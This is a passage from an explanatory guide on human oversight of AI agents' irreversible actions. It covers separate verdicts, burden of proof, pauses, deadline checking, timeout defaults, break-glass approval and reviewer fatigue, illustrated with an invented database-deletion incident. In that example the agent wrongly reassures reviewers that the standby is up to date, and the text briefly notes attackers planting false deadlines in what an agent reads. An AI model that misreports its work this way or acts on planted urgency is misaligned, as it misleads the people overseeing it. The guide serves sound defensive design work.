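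**An AI opponent.** Software can present the case against a decision, so that no group member has to risk their standing among colleagues by doing it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this with 350 people in 120 groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). The groups again predicted whether defendants would reoffend, but this time each person made a private prediction before seeing an AI model's advice. The groups then discussed the case and decided by majority.

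Some groups had no opponent. In the others, GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, argued either against the AI's advice or against the majority's first opinion. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion. Only the version that argued against the AI's advice throughout improved accuracy significantly, and the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.047). If none of the four versions had any effect, four independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 18% of the time.

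The improvement came mainly on cases like those the AI model had learned from, with no clear benefit on unfamiliar cases, where its advice was least reliable. Compared with members of some other groups, members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lower and their teammates' information as less useful. Some participants began to ignore the opponent when it repeated itself.

For approval requests, the result gives some reason to direct the criticism at the agent's proposal rather than at the reviewers. Current language models can probably find better objections than GPT-3.5 could. But an AI opponent that sees only the agent's summary will miss whatever the summary leaves out, so it also needs access to the records. It should join only after the reviewers have given their separate verdicts, so that its opinion doesn't influence them.

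**Anonymous objections.** Software can pass on a junior person's objection without naming them, but this may not make them feel safer. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, an AI posted its own arguments against the majority. In another, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

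The AI's own arguments made the atmosphere more flexible and members more satisfied. The private channel led juniors to take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The experiment compared how people experienced the discussion, so it does not show that either version improved decisions. An earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), quotes a junior who felt less isolated when an AI argued against the group: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Juniors' sense of safety rose only slightly in that study, and the increase was not statistically significant.

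Anonymity works poorly in a small review group. If only the security engineer has read the agent's command log, everyone will know who raised a concern about it. The others also need to know who to ask for details.

**Repeating a challenge.** Some airlines train pilots to take control of the aircraft if they have challenged a colleague twice without getting a proper response. The rule is for cases where the colleague may be incapacitated or fixed on a mistake, and it lets the other pilot act without winning an argument. A review group can use a similar rule, in which an objector states the concern, repeats it once if nobody answers it with evidence, and then lets the refusal stand. This should be easier than in a cockpit, because a reviewer with a veto only has to leave their "no" in place, while a pilot has to take over the flying. Nobody has tested the rule on reviews of AI agents.

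### When objectors have to prove the danger

The teleconference before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows how a group can override an objection without answering it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber seals in the rockets' joints from working properly. The forecast was colder than for any earlier launch, and they had incomplete data on how the seals performed in the cold.

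NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's team left the call to confer privately, and its managers reversed the advice over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board. Members of the Thiokol team later told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that they were used to having to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

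We can't tell from one disaster how often this happens, because people rarely investigate similar arguments that ended well. But the case shows why the burden of proof matters. When evidence is missing, a group will approve an action if objectors must prove it is harmful, but refuse it if supporters must show it is safe.

For an irreversible action, the people who want to approve it should have to supply the evidence. An objector needs to give a specific reason, such as "nobody has tested a backup", but does not have to prove that the backup will fail. The rule can be weaker for reversible actions, because a mistaken approval does less harm and refusals based only on missing data could stop useful work.

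The Challenger decision also shows why the final vote should stay with the people who examined the evidence. If managers can confer privately and return with a different answer, the reviewers' veto has little force. If an organisation lets someone overrule a refusal, that person should do so openly and under their own name, with the objection attached.

### Ending a deadlock

Some disagreements will remain after the second vote. The group should know beforehand how these will be handled, because exhausted people who have to invent a rule may choose whichever one ends the meeting soonest. An arbiter can decide on a reversible action, but an irreversible action that needs everyone's approval stays blocked.

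Work can continue after an objector blocks the action. The objector says what evidence or change would allow them to approve it, and the group asks someone to obtain it or asks the agent for a safer alternative. The group votes again only when it has something new to consider, because repeating the vote on the same facts mainly tests how long the objector can hold out. The same applies if the agent resends the request in different words, so the software should show reviewers the earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

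Reviewers should not break a tie by deferring to the agent, as some of the groups using COMPAS did with the algorithm. They also should not settle on a compromise that carries the same danger. For example, deleting half of a damaged database may still destroy the only copy of some orders. If waiting could cause serious harm, the group needs to decide separately what it can safely do in the meantime.

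### The deletion vote at 02:40

In the invented example, the three reviewers first judge the deletion request without reading the agent's explanation. The database engineer refuses, estimating a 95% chance of harm because orders are missing from the standby. The security engineer finds no sign of outside interference in the command log and approves, with an estimate of 5%. The incident lead, who wants customers back online, approves with an estimate of 10% before the disk reading arrives. They then open the explanation, in which the agent claims that the standby is fully up to date, and the security engineer lowers the estimate to 2%. When the software reveals the verdicts, each person reports what they found before anyone argues. The incident lead asks whether the database engineer could have misread the times, so the engineer reruns the query in front of the others and gets the same result.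 In the second vote all three refuse. They record that they would reconsider once somebody has copied the original to another disk and tested the copy, and the incident lead adds a concern that the disk may fill up before then. If they had started with an open discussion, the group might have heard the lead's wish to restore service and the agent's reassurance first, and a tired database engineer would have had to argue against both.

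## Deliberate pauses before approval

After discussing an approval request, a group can still wait before letting the action run. Waiting is useful if someone finds new information, has second thoughts or cancels the action in time, but waiting alone doesn't make any of these happen. An ordinary permission prompt already makes the agent wait for an answer, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

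### Four kinds of pause

| Pause | How it works | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Question stop | Reviewers put other work aside for a few minutes and answer set questions | New information, if a question sends someone to look; second thoughts |
| Fixed delay | The group approves the action, but software waits a set time before running it | A chance to cancel; new information, if someone keeps looking |
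| Recovery break | Reviewers leave the task and rest | Second thoughts with a clearer head |
| Halt | Anyone who sees a danger stops the action at once | A chance to cancel; time to find out more |

Recovery breaks are mainly a remedy for tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing them but report no test of their own.

The value of a fixed delay depends on what people do with it. Let *p* be the chance that an approved action is harmful, *d* the chance that someone discovers the danger during the delay and cancels, *M* the cost of a miss and *W* the cost of waiting. The delay is worthwhile when

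*p* × *d* × *M* > *W*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a deletion has passed a good check but still has a 0.6% chance of being harmful. If a harmful deletion would cost $2 million and further checking during a one-day delay has a 50% chance of exposing the problem, the delay saves $6,000 on average, probably far more than the extra day of disk space costs. If nobody checks anything during the delay, the chance of exposing the problem may be close to zero and the delay achieves almost nothing. Similarly, a bank that holds a suspicious transfer needs somebody to phone the customer before the hold ends. Some problems come to light without a search, as when customers report missing orders.

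### Checklists in surgery

The best evidence on question stops comes from surgical teams rather than people reviewing software. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through at set moments. Just before the first cut, for example, everyone stops for what surgeons call a time-out, to confirm the patient, the operation and the place on the body.

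Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and compared results before and after. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, according to *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

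Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and it became compulsory in Ontario. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the study found no difference in deaths after adjusting for patients' risk. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

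Chance is unlikely to explain this result. The study covered 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after it, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. If patients are treated as independent, chance would rarely move the complication rate in groups this large by more than about 0.16 percentage points. If complications had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, Ontario's rate would have dropped to about 2.5%.

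Both studies have weak designs, which could explain the difference. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement made at the same time would look like an effect of the checklist. Patient Safety Solutions notes that results improved even though teams did not complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or a change in hospital culture caused the improvement. In a response published by Longwoods, Canadian authors objected to the Ontario study's retrospective method, though some of them had helped to introduce the checklist and had a stake in its success. The Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which may miss many complications. But if the records missed about the same share before and after the checklist was introduced, a large improvement would still have shown up.

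Another explanation is that many Ontario teams went through the checklist without paying attention. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers remarks by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study. Its headline suggests that hospitals may have overstated how fully their teams used the checklist. Urbach and colleagues had asked hospitals when they adopted the checklist, but an adoption date does not show what happened in the operating room. *Surgical checklists* praises the checklist's benefits but acknowledges that some teams carry it out poorly.

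Later reviews have not settled whether surgical checklists improve patient outcomes. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists* covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them a randomised trial. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies with mixed results. In one Finnish study of 150 neurosurgery patients, unplanned readmissions fell from 25.3% to 10.4%, but the drop in complications was not significant. A study of 45,591 patients in 28 European nations found no clear relationship between checklist use and deaths within individual countries.

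Inattention may be part of the explanation, but nobody has shown how much of it. An organisation that orders every review group to pause resembles Ontario more than the eight hospitals in the study, so it should not expect a large improvement from the order alone.

### Making people wait for an AI

Experiments on AI advice have tested forced waiting more directly, usually with people working alone. In one version of their meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues displayed "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared, hoping that people would use the time to form their own answer. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 48% of the time in the three versions that held back the suggestion and 64% of the time when they saw it immediately. The 48% figure combines all three versions, so the effect of the wait alone is unknown.

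*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested pauses before and after an AI's advice. Participants answered questions with a simulated AI and regularly rated their trust in it out of 10. When trust was below 5, some participants saw "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. This did not noticeably improve their decisions. When trust was above 8, some participants saw the advice first and then had to consider it for 10 seconds before giving a final answer. This reduced over-reliance. Because the two pauses were used at different levels of trust, the study can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of trust. It also tested the pauses on only one task. Still, it makes sense that a pause works better when people already have the advice to examine.

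People also need a reason to use the time. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to write a short essay. One group could not have a chatbot write text for them until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. Another group got this option after a matched waiting time, whatever they had written. Of the 60 people in the second group who got the option before they finished, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument, and 16 of those had written nothing.

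Requiring people to engage did not clearly improve their judgement either. When participants later looked for errors in AI-written passages without help, overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. The people who had to write first finished this task about three minutes faster than those who had only waited. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the waiting group separately and a faulty timer kept the feature from 14 of its members.

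Waiting can even make an AI's answer seem better than it is. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 240 people used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with answers that began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after the 2-second wait and about 6.1 after the longer ones. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no such benefit when users voted on answers they had watched appear, and long waits made users less likely to ask another question. The effect may be small or depend on the setting. Even so, an approval screen should not show a "thinking" message before the agent's explanation when no extra checking is taking place.

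### Delays on agents' actions

No known experiment has tested an enforced delay on approvals of an agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which volunteers could take as long as they liked. Those who read the plain log took longer than those who saw the consequences set out, yet they approved more harmful requests. This weakly suggests that what reviewers were shown mattered more than how long they took.

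Some designs already include a fixed delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that medium-risk actions trigger a notification and a short window, such as 30 seconds, in which the user can cancel. That is long enough to stop a slip, such as an email to the wrong person, but too short for a review. The volunteers who were shown the consequences took a median of 33 seconds to decide. At that pace, more than half of reviewers would still be deciding when the window closed, even if they opened the notification immediately.

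Software can also build the delay into the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use reversible steps where possible, including drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. A recycle bin delays a deletion, so anyone who misses the file can get it back. This is often better than making people wait for approval, because work can continue. It does not help when the deletion is meant to free disk space, since the file still takes up room.

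### Specifying a pause

A working pause needs rules written before anyone is under pressure. Nobody has tested the following version, which applies to irreversible actions.

| | Question stop | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The group is about to take its final vote | The group has approved an action that can safely wait |
| Length | As long as the answers take | Long enough for a named check, such as 24 hours to test a copy |
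| Questions | What will be gone for good? What assumption does approval rest on, and who checked it? What evidence would change your mind? | What have we learned since the vote? Would we approve this now? |
| Who may end it | The group, once every reviewer has answered | Any reviewer may cancel the action; only the whole group may shorten the delay |
| What the agent may do meanwhile | Read records and answer questions | Read records, make copies and run tests that change nothing important |
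| What happens at the end | The group votes | Software repeats the most important check, and the reviewers confirm or refuse |

The questions about assumptions and evidence come from Mitchell and colleagues, who suggest asking them at high-stakes moments. Each reviewer should answer in their own words and name a source.

Pauses should be rare. *Adjust for Trust* also tested short notes on why the AI's advice might be wrong. When people trusted the AI highly, the notes reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, but they helped less when shown every time. Set questions could also lose their effect if they appear before every server restart.

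During a fixed delay, the agent must not do anything that makes the held action harder to refuse. If it is waiting to delete a database, for instance, it should not remove the backups or fill the remaining disk space. It should also be unable to resubmit the deletion under another name. The action should not run unless someone confirms it after the final check, since silence after a long delay may mean only that everyone has forgotten about it.

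A fixed delay can also make the original vote less careful. Reviewers may approve more readily if they believe they can cancel later, and each may then leave the checking during the delay to someone else. Assigning one person a specific check should reduce this risk.

**The right to call a halt.** Anyone who learns of a danger, including people outside the review group, should be able to halt the action. A customer support worker, for example, may be the first to hear that orders have disappeared. Some factories similarly let any worker stop the production line. One person can start a halt, but ending it should require the group's agreement and an answer to the concern. If the action is reversible and delay is harmful, the halt can expire after a few minutes unless a reviewer finds the concern valid. Otherwise one false alarm could keep customers locked out for hours.

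Stopping an agent halfway through its work can cause damage too. If a halt interrupts a switch between databases, some customers may write to the old one and some to the new. Engineers need to decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop, and the halt should take it to the nearest of those points.

### When a pause becomes a ritual

A pause can gradually become a ritual that people complete only so they can do what they have already decided. The questions appear before harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, and the answers are nearly always the same. One person starts answering for everybody while the others carry on with their work.

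Completion records look the same whether or not the reviewer was thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay constant, or that do not grow when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance. People can also learn to game them. Review time is a particularly weak measure during an enforced delay, because everyone waits equally long whether they are thinking or not.

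The written answers are more informative. If a reviewer answers "nothing" when asked what a database deletion will destroy, or several reviews contain identical sentences, the questions have probably stopped working. An organisation can also count how often a pause leads someone to open a record, correct a fact or change the action. Counting only cancellations is less useful, because a long run without any does not prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 1% of actions are harmful, there is about a 37% chance that 100 pauses will include no harmful actions. Planting a harmful action as a test can help to show whether reviewers are missing harmful actions or have had none to catch.

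If reviewers rarely find anything during a pause, the organisation should first try changing the questions or limiting the pause to riskier actions. A longer pause would probably add waiting time without getting reviewers to think more.

### Holding the deletion for 24 hours

In the invented example, the company immediately approves the switch to the standby database. Customers can use the service again, though the 47 minutes of missing orders will not appear until someone restores them. The three reviewers have refused the deletion and agree not to vote on it again for at least 24 hours. Because the 24 hours would end at 02:40, they schedule the vote for the following working morning. Meanwhile, the agent may copy the original to another disk, but it may not alter or delete the original or ask again to do so. The database engineer will test the copy after sleeping, and the security engineer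 will save any evidence of what caused the damage. Anyone at the company can halt the deletion if it starts. The hold does not free any disk space, so the group still has to find out whether the original can stay where it is past 03:10.

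## Deciding against a deadline

A planned delay is possible only when the action can wait. If an approval request comes with a deadline, reviewers should first find out whether the deadline is real, because the agent asking for approval is often the only source for it. A false deadline can push reviewers into approving an irreversible action without the checks that would have exposed the danger.

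### Checking the deadline

Reviewers need to know what will happen when the time runs out, how anyone knows this, and whether someone can move the deadline. The right check depends on where the deadline comes from:

| Source of the deadline | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical limit | A disk is filling up | Read the free space and the rate at which it is shrinking |
| Another organisation | A bank stops taking payments at 17:00 | Look up the rule or phone the bank |
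| The approval software | The request expires after 10 minutes | Ask whether the agent can send it again |
| The agent alone | "This must run now" | Ask for a measurement, and treat the deadline as unknown until one arrives |

An agent can miscalculate a deadline from an accurate measurement taken at an unusual moment. If a disk has 60 GB free and is filling at 2 GB a minute, it will be full in 30 minutes. But if the agent measured that rate during a short burst of activity, and the disk normally fills at 0.2 GB a minute, there are about five hours left. An attacker could also plant a false deadline in something the agent reads, for the same reason that fraudsters hurry their victims.

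Some harm starts at a particular time, as when a disk fills up, while other harm builds steadily, as when customers cannot use a service. Steady harm is a reason to work quickly, but it doesn't set a deadline for approving an action. When harm will start at a particular time, the group has to decide early enough for the action to finish first. If a disk will be full at 03:10 and clearing space takes eight minutes, the group has to decide by 03:02.

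When nobody can quickly confirm a deadline, the group can take easy, reversible precautions in case it is real, but an unconfirmed deadline is not a good reason to approve an irreversible action.

### Gaining time and narrowing the decision

While one person checks the deadline, the others can start on the steps below. Nobody has tested this order of work on reviews of AI agents.

1. *Take a holding action.* A *holding action* is a reversible step that limits harm and gains time for a proper decision. Examples include adding disk space, suspending a password that may have been stolen, or making a database read-only so that nothing in it can change.
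2. *Shrink the request.* The group asks which part it must decide before the deadline and leaves the rest for later. An agent may ask to replace a faulty server and erase the old one, for instance, when only the replacement is urgent.
3. *Apply rules agreed beforehand.* A rule such as "never delete the last copy during an outage" settles a question that tired or frightened people might otherwise argue about.
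4. *Fix what silence means.* Everyone should know what the software will do if the reviewers have not answered when the time runs out.

Holding actions can cause harm too. Making a database read-only protects its records but stops customers from placing orders. A person should therefore confirm that the action is reversible, and the group should name someone to end it at a set time. Organisations can prepare a list of tested holding actions so that one reviewer can start any of them without waiting for the group.

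### How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

In all the experiments on time pressure, people receive advice from an AI and decide alone, so these experiments too are only indirect evidence about approval requests.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether a few extra seconds reduce *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class while seeing an AI's prediction. After training, each worker judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of the students, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with a wrong one. Workers rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the 95% interval for 15 extra seconds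 runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

Their second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident. Others had the same average time, divided evenly or at random. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without the AI.

The cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong show why. People without the AI judged 61.8% of these students correctly. People who saw its prediction and had the same 25 seconds judged only 37.5% correctly. Telling them that the AI was unsure raised this to 43.8%. Extra time therefore did not undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer first. A University of Chicago news article reports a similar effect in writing. People who had AI from the start returned to their source documents less often, and may not have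 thought further about the argument even when they had enough time.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time was up. They could still answer after that. Each arrow in the table runs from the result without a timer to the result with one:

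| What people saw | Score, with 1 as perfect | Seconds per puzzle | Followed the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| The AI's answer at once | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| The AI's answer after giving their own | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Under time pressure, AI advice protected people's average scores, because the AI was right more often than not. The advice also led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes, especially when they saw its answer immediately. For a review group, a good average does not make up for mistakenly approving an action that deletes a database.

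In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. The rise in over-reliance was not significant (*p* = 0.13), apparently because people kept hurrying after the timer disappeared. If reviewers do the same, an extra hour alone will not make them slow down. Once a holding action has removed the deadline, the group should reread the facts and vote again.

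Seeing the AI's answer immediately may also hurt some people's accuracy more than others'. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how much they over-relied on the AI. Under time pressure, the half who over-relied more scored about 55% on hard puzzles if they saw the AI's answer immediately and about 70% if they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirming.

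In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of an important medical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, so time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent.

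In those cases, time pressure may have made the experts' estimates worse. They were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (*p* = 0.017). More experienced experts relied on it less. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

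Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had for a final decision. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. They followed the AI less often when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of shortening the first stage depended on the task. Of the earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, one found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another found less.

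One explanation is that hurried people keep whichever answer came first, either the AI's, if it was on the screen from the start, or their own, if they had already committed to one. This fits most of the results, though in Swaroop's experiment over-reliance rose slightly under time pressure even among people who answered first. If the explanation is right, separate verdicts are worth keeping in an emergency because they give reviewers a first answer that isn't the agent's.

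### Groups in a hurry

Haste probably does extra damage in a group, because some important facts may be known to only one member. In the earlier illustration, a fact that all three reviewers know comes up about 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. If rushing halves each person's chance of mentioning a fact, those figures fall to 39% (1 − 0.85³) and 15%. The chance of hearing the fact falls by about two-fifths if everyone knows it and by half if only one person does, so the discussion leans further towards what everyone already knew.

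A deadline also makes the first opinion harder to change. Each further question takes time, and the person asking can seem to be causing the emergency rather than preventing a mistake.

A short review should therefore cut general discussion before it cuts separate verdicts or reports from each reviewer. With 10 minutes left, a group could divide the time like this:

| Minutes | What the group does |
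|---|---|
| 2 | Each reviewer records a verdict and the main reason |
| 3 | Each reviewer takes one minute to report what they found in their own source |
| 3 | The group examines the fact that most divides it |
| 1 | Everyone votes again |
| 1 | Someone records the decision and tells the agent |

These timings are a suggestion, and the group would need to practice them. They assume that the reviewers have already checked their sources. If they haven't, 10 minutes may be too short for any irreversible decision, and the group should focus on a holding action instead. Someone outside the discussion should watch the clock for the reviewers.

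### When nobody answers in time

Approval software needs a default for requests that run out of time:

| Default | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request closes and the agent looks for another way | Harm from leaving the problem unsolved |
| Approve | The action runs | A harmful action runs without review |
| Hold | The action stays blocked, the request stays open, and the software calls the next reviewer on a list | The request waits while harm builds up |

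How software handles requests that time out can matter more than how good the reviewers are. Suppose three careful reviewers, any of whom can veto an action, catch 99.2% of the harmful actions they consider, but one request in ten times out, whether or not it is harmful. If the software approves those requests, the catch rate falls to 89.3%. If it refuses or holds them, the catch rate is about 99.3%, but the share of harmless actions blocked rises from 14.3% to 22.9%.

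Approval by default is also easy to exploit. An attacker who controls an agent can send a dangerous request at night or during another emergency, when reviewers are least likely to answer. Even without an attacker, reviewers who know that unanswered requests are approved may let the deadline pass to avoid making an awkward decision.

For irreversible actions, holding is usually the best default. It blocks the action just as a refusal would, but keeps someone working on the problem. Refusing suits requests that go out of date, such as a purchase at a price that has since changed. Approving makes sense only when the action is reversible, waiting would do serious harm, and someone has agreed to the default beforehand. Even then, the software should first try a second reviewer.

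A timeout is different from a disagreement. If the reviewers have answered and one has refused an irreversible action, the deadline should not turn that refusal into an approval. Otherwise, people who want the action could get it approved by prolonging the discussion until time runs out.

### Comparing the cost of approving and waiting

The same deadline can justify approving one action and refusing another. The earlier formula for choosing between them counted the cost of refusing only when the action was harmless. In an outage, waiting costs money either way. With *p* again the chance of harm, *M* the cost of a miss and *W* the cost of waiting, refusing is cheaper when

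*p* × *M* > *W*.

The figures below are invented and apply to the 02:40 example before anyone has compared the two databases:

| | Switch to the standby | Delete the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is harmful | 5% | 10% |
| Cost if it is harmful | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected cost of approving | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Approve | Refuse |

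A bad switch costs $200,000, with $180,000 from leaving customers without service for another hour and $20,000 from engineers' repair work. Refusing the switch also leaves customers without service for that hour, so it is certain to cost $180,000. A bad deletion permanently destroys orders, while refusing the deletion costs $20,000 for temporary disk space and the work of adding it. If the group had to give a single yes or no for both actions, either answer would be expensive.

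The deletion also shows why reviewers need to check the deadline. Suppose the company could find no more disk space, and a full disk would stop the standby for an hour. Waiting would then cost $180,000 instead of $20,000, only slightly less than the expected cost of deleting, and the chance of harm needed to justify refusal would rise from 1% to 9%. Reviewers who believed a false deadline could easily approve an action that they should have refused. Once the database engineer has found the missing orders and put the chance of harm at 95%, the expected cost of deleting is $1.9 million, far more than the cost of waiting even if the deadline is real.

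Rough estimates are enough for this comparison. During an emergency people rarely know the losses to within a factor of two, but in the table the larger loss is at least ten times the smaller. If the two losses are close, the group should look for a holding action instead of arguing about the estimates.

### Emergency approval by one person

Sometimes the deadline is real, no holding action will work and the group cannot meet in time. An organisation can then let one named person approve the action alone and have the group review the decision afterwards. Engineers call this "break-glass" access, after the glass that covers a fire alarm.

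The exception needs narrow limits. The approver should not be the person who set the agent's task, and should confirm the deadline from a source other than the agent. The approval should cover only one exact action and expire within minutes. The software should alert the rest of the group immediately, because someone who wakes up a minute later may still be able to stop the action.

Emergency approval is safest for reversible actions, because a later review can still correct a mistake. For an irreversible action, the approver should at least phone a second person who knows the system. Approving it alone is defensible only if waiting would also cause serious, irreversible harm, such as an injury to a patient.

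The group should review each emergency approval by the next working day. It should ask whether the deadline was real, whether a holding action would have worked and whether the group would have approved the action on the evidence available at the time. It should not infer the answers from a good outcome, since most actions that skip a proper review will turn out to be harmless.

Frequent use of emergency approval would undo much of the benefit of group review. In the earlier arithmetic, one careful reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions, and a group of three, each with a veto, misses 0.8%. If 5% of harmful actions go through emergency approval by one person, the overall share missed rises to about 1.8%. If 20% do, it rises to about 4.6%. These figures may well be too low, because a reviewer acting alone in a hurry may miss more than 20%.

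A limit on emergency approvals works better if reaching it forces the organisation to change something, because a strict cap could block action in a real emergency. For example, after the second emergency approval in a month, managers could have to add reviewers to the night rota or prepare a new holding action. The European Union's TechDispatch recommends that organisations give reviewers appropriate and sufficient time, which a team that keeps needing emergency approvals is not getting.

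### The 03:10 deadline

In the invented example, the incident lead finds that the disk had 24 GB free at 02:40 and is filling at 0.8 GB a minute, so the agent is right that it will be full at 03:10 if nothing changes. But most of the new data is detailed logs, which the agent switched on while looking for the fault. At 02:50, with 16 GB left, the lead sends new logs to a different disk. Anyone can reverse this holding action, and it keeps the logs as evidence. The original disk now fills at only 0.05 GB a minute and will not be full until 08:10, which gives the company more than five hours to add space. The original database can stay where it is until the group votes again. If the reviewers had not answered by 03:00, the software would have kept the deletion on hold and phoned the next database engineer on the list.

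## Reviewers who are tired or otherwise impaired

Moving the deadline to 08:10 doesn't help the database engineer, who has been awake for 19 hours. Even with more time, a group still has to decide whether each member is fit to review. People call many different problems tiredness, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a coffee break doesn't replace a night's sleep, and neither restores a skill that someone hasn't used for a year.

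| Cause | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A long spell of watching | Attention drifts and people overlook signals | Swapping watchers |
| Rare danger | People search less carefully because they hardly ever find anything | Fewer harmless requests |
| Lost sleep | Lapses, slow reactions, sticking to a failing plan | Sleep; another reviewer |
| The body's night | Alertness drops in the early hours, even after enough sleep | A reviewer for whom it is daytime |
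| Alcohol, illness or sedating medicine | Slower and poorer judgement | Another reviewer |
| Lost skill | The reviewer no longer recognises a dangerous action | Regular practice without AI |

Nearly all the evidence on these causes comes from other kinds of work, and much of it is older than AI agents.

### Long watches and rare dangers

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps and responded to its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and the figure rose only slightly over the following hour. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental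 Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued from later experiments that watching for a rare signal is demanding work that uses up attention, rather than merely boring.

Mackworth's figures come from people watching a dial, and they may not carry over to someone answering approval requests, who has more to do. They apply best to an operator who watches a stream of actions that software has already approved and is ready to reverse a bad one. It would be sensible for that operator to swap with a colleague every half-hour or so.

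People also miss things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

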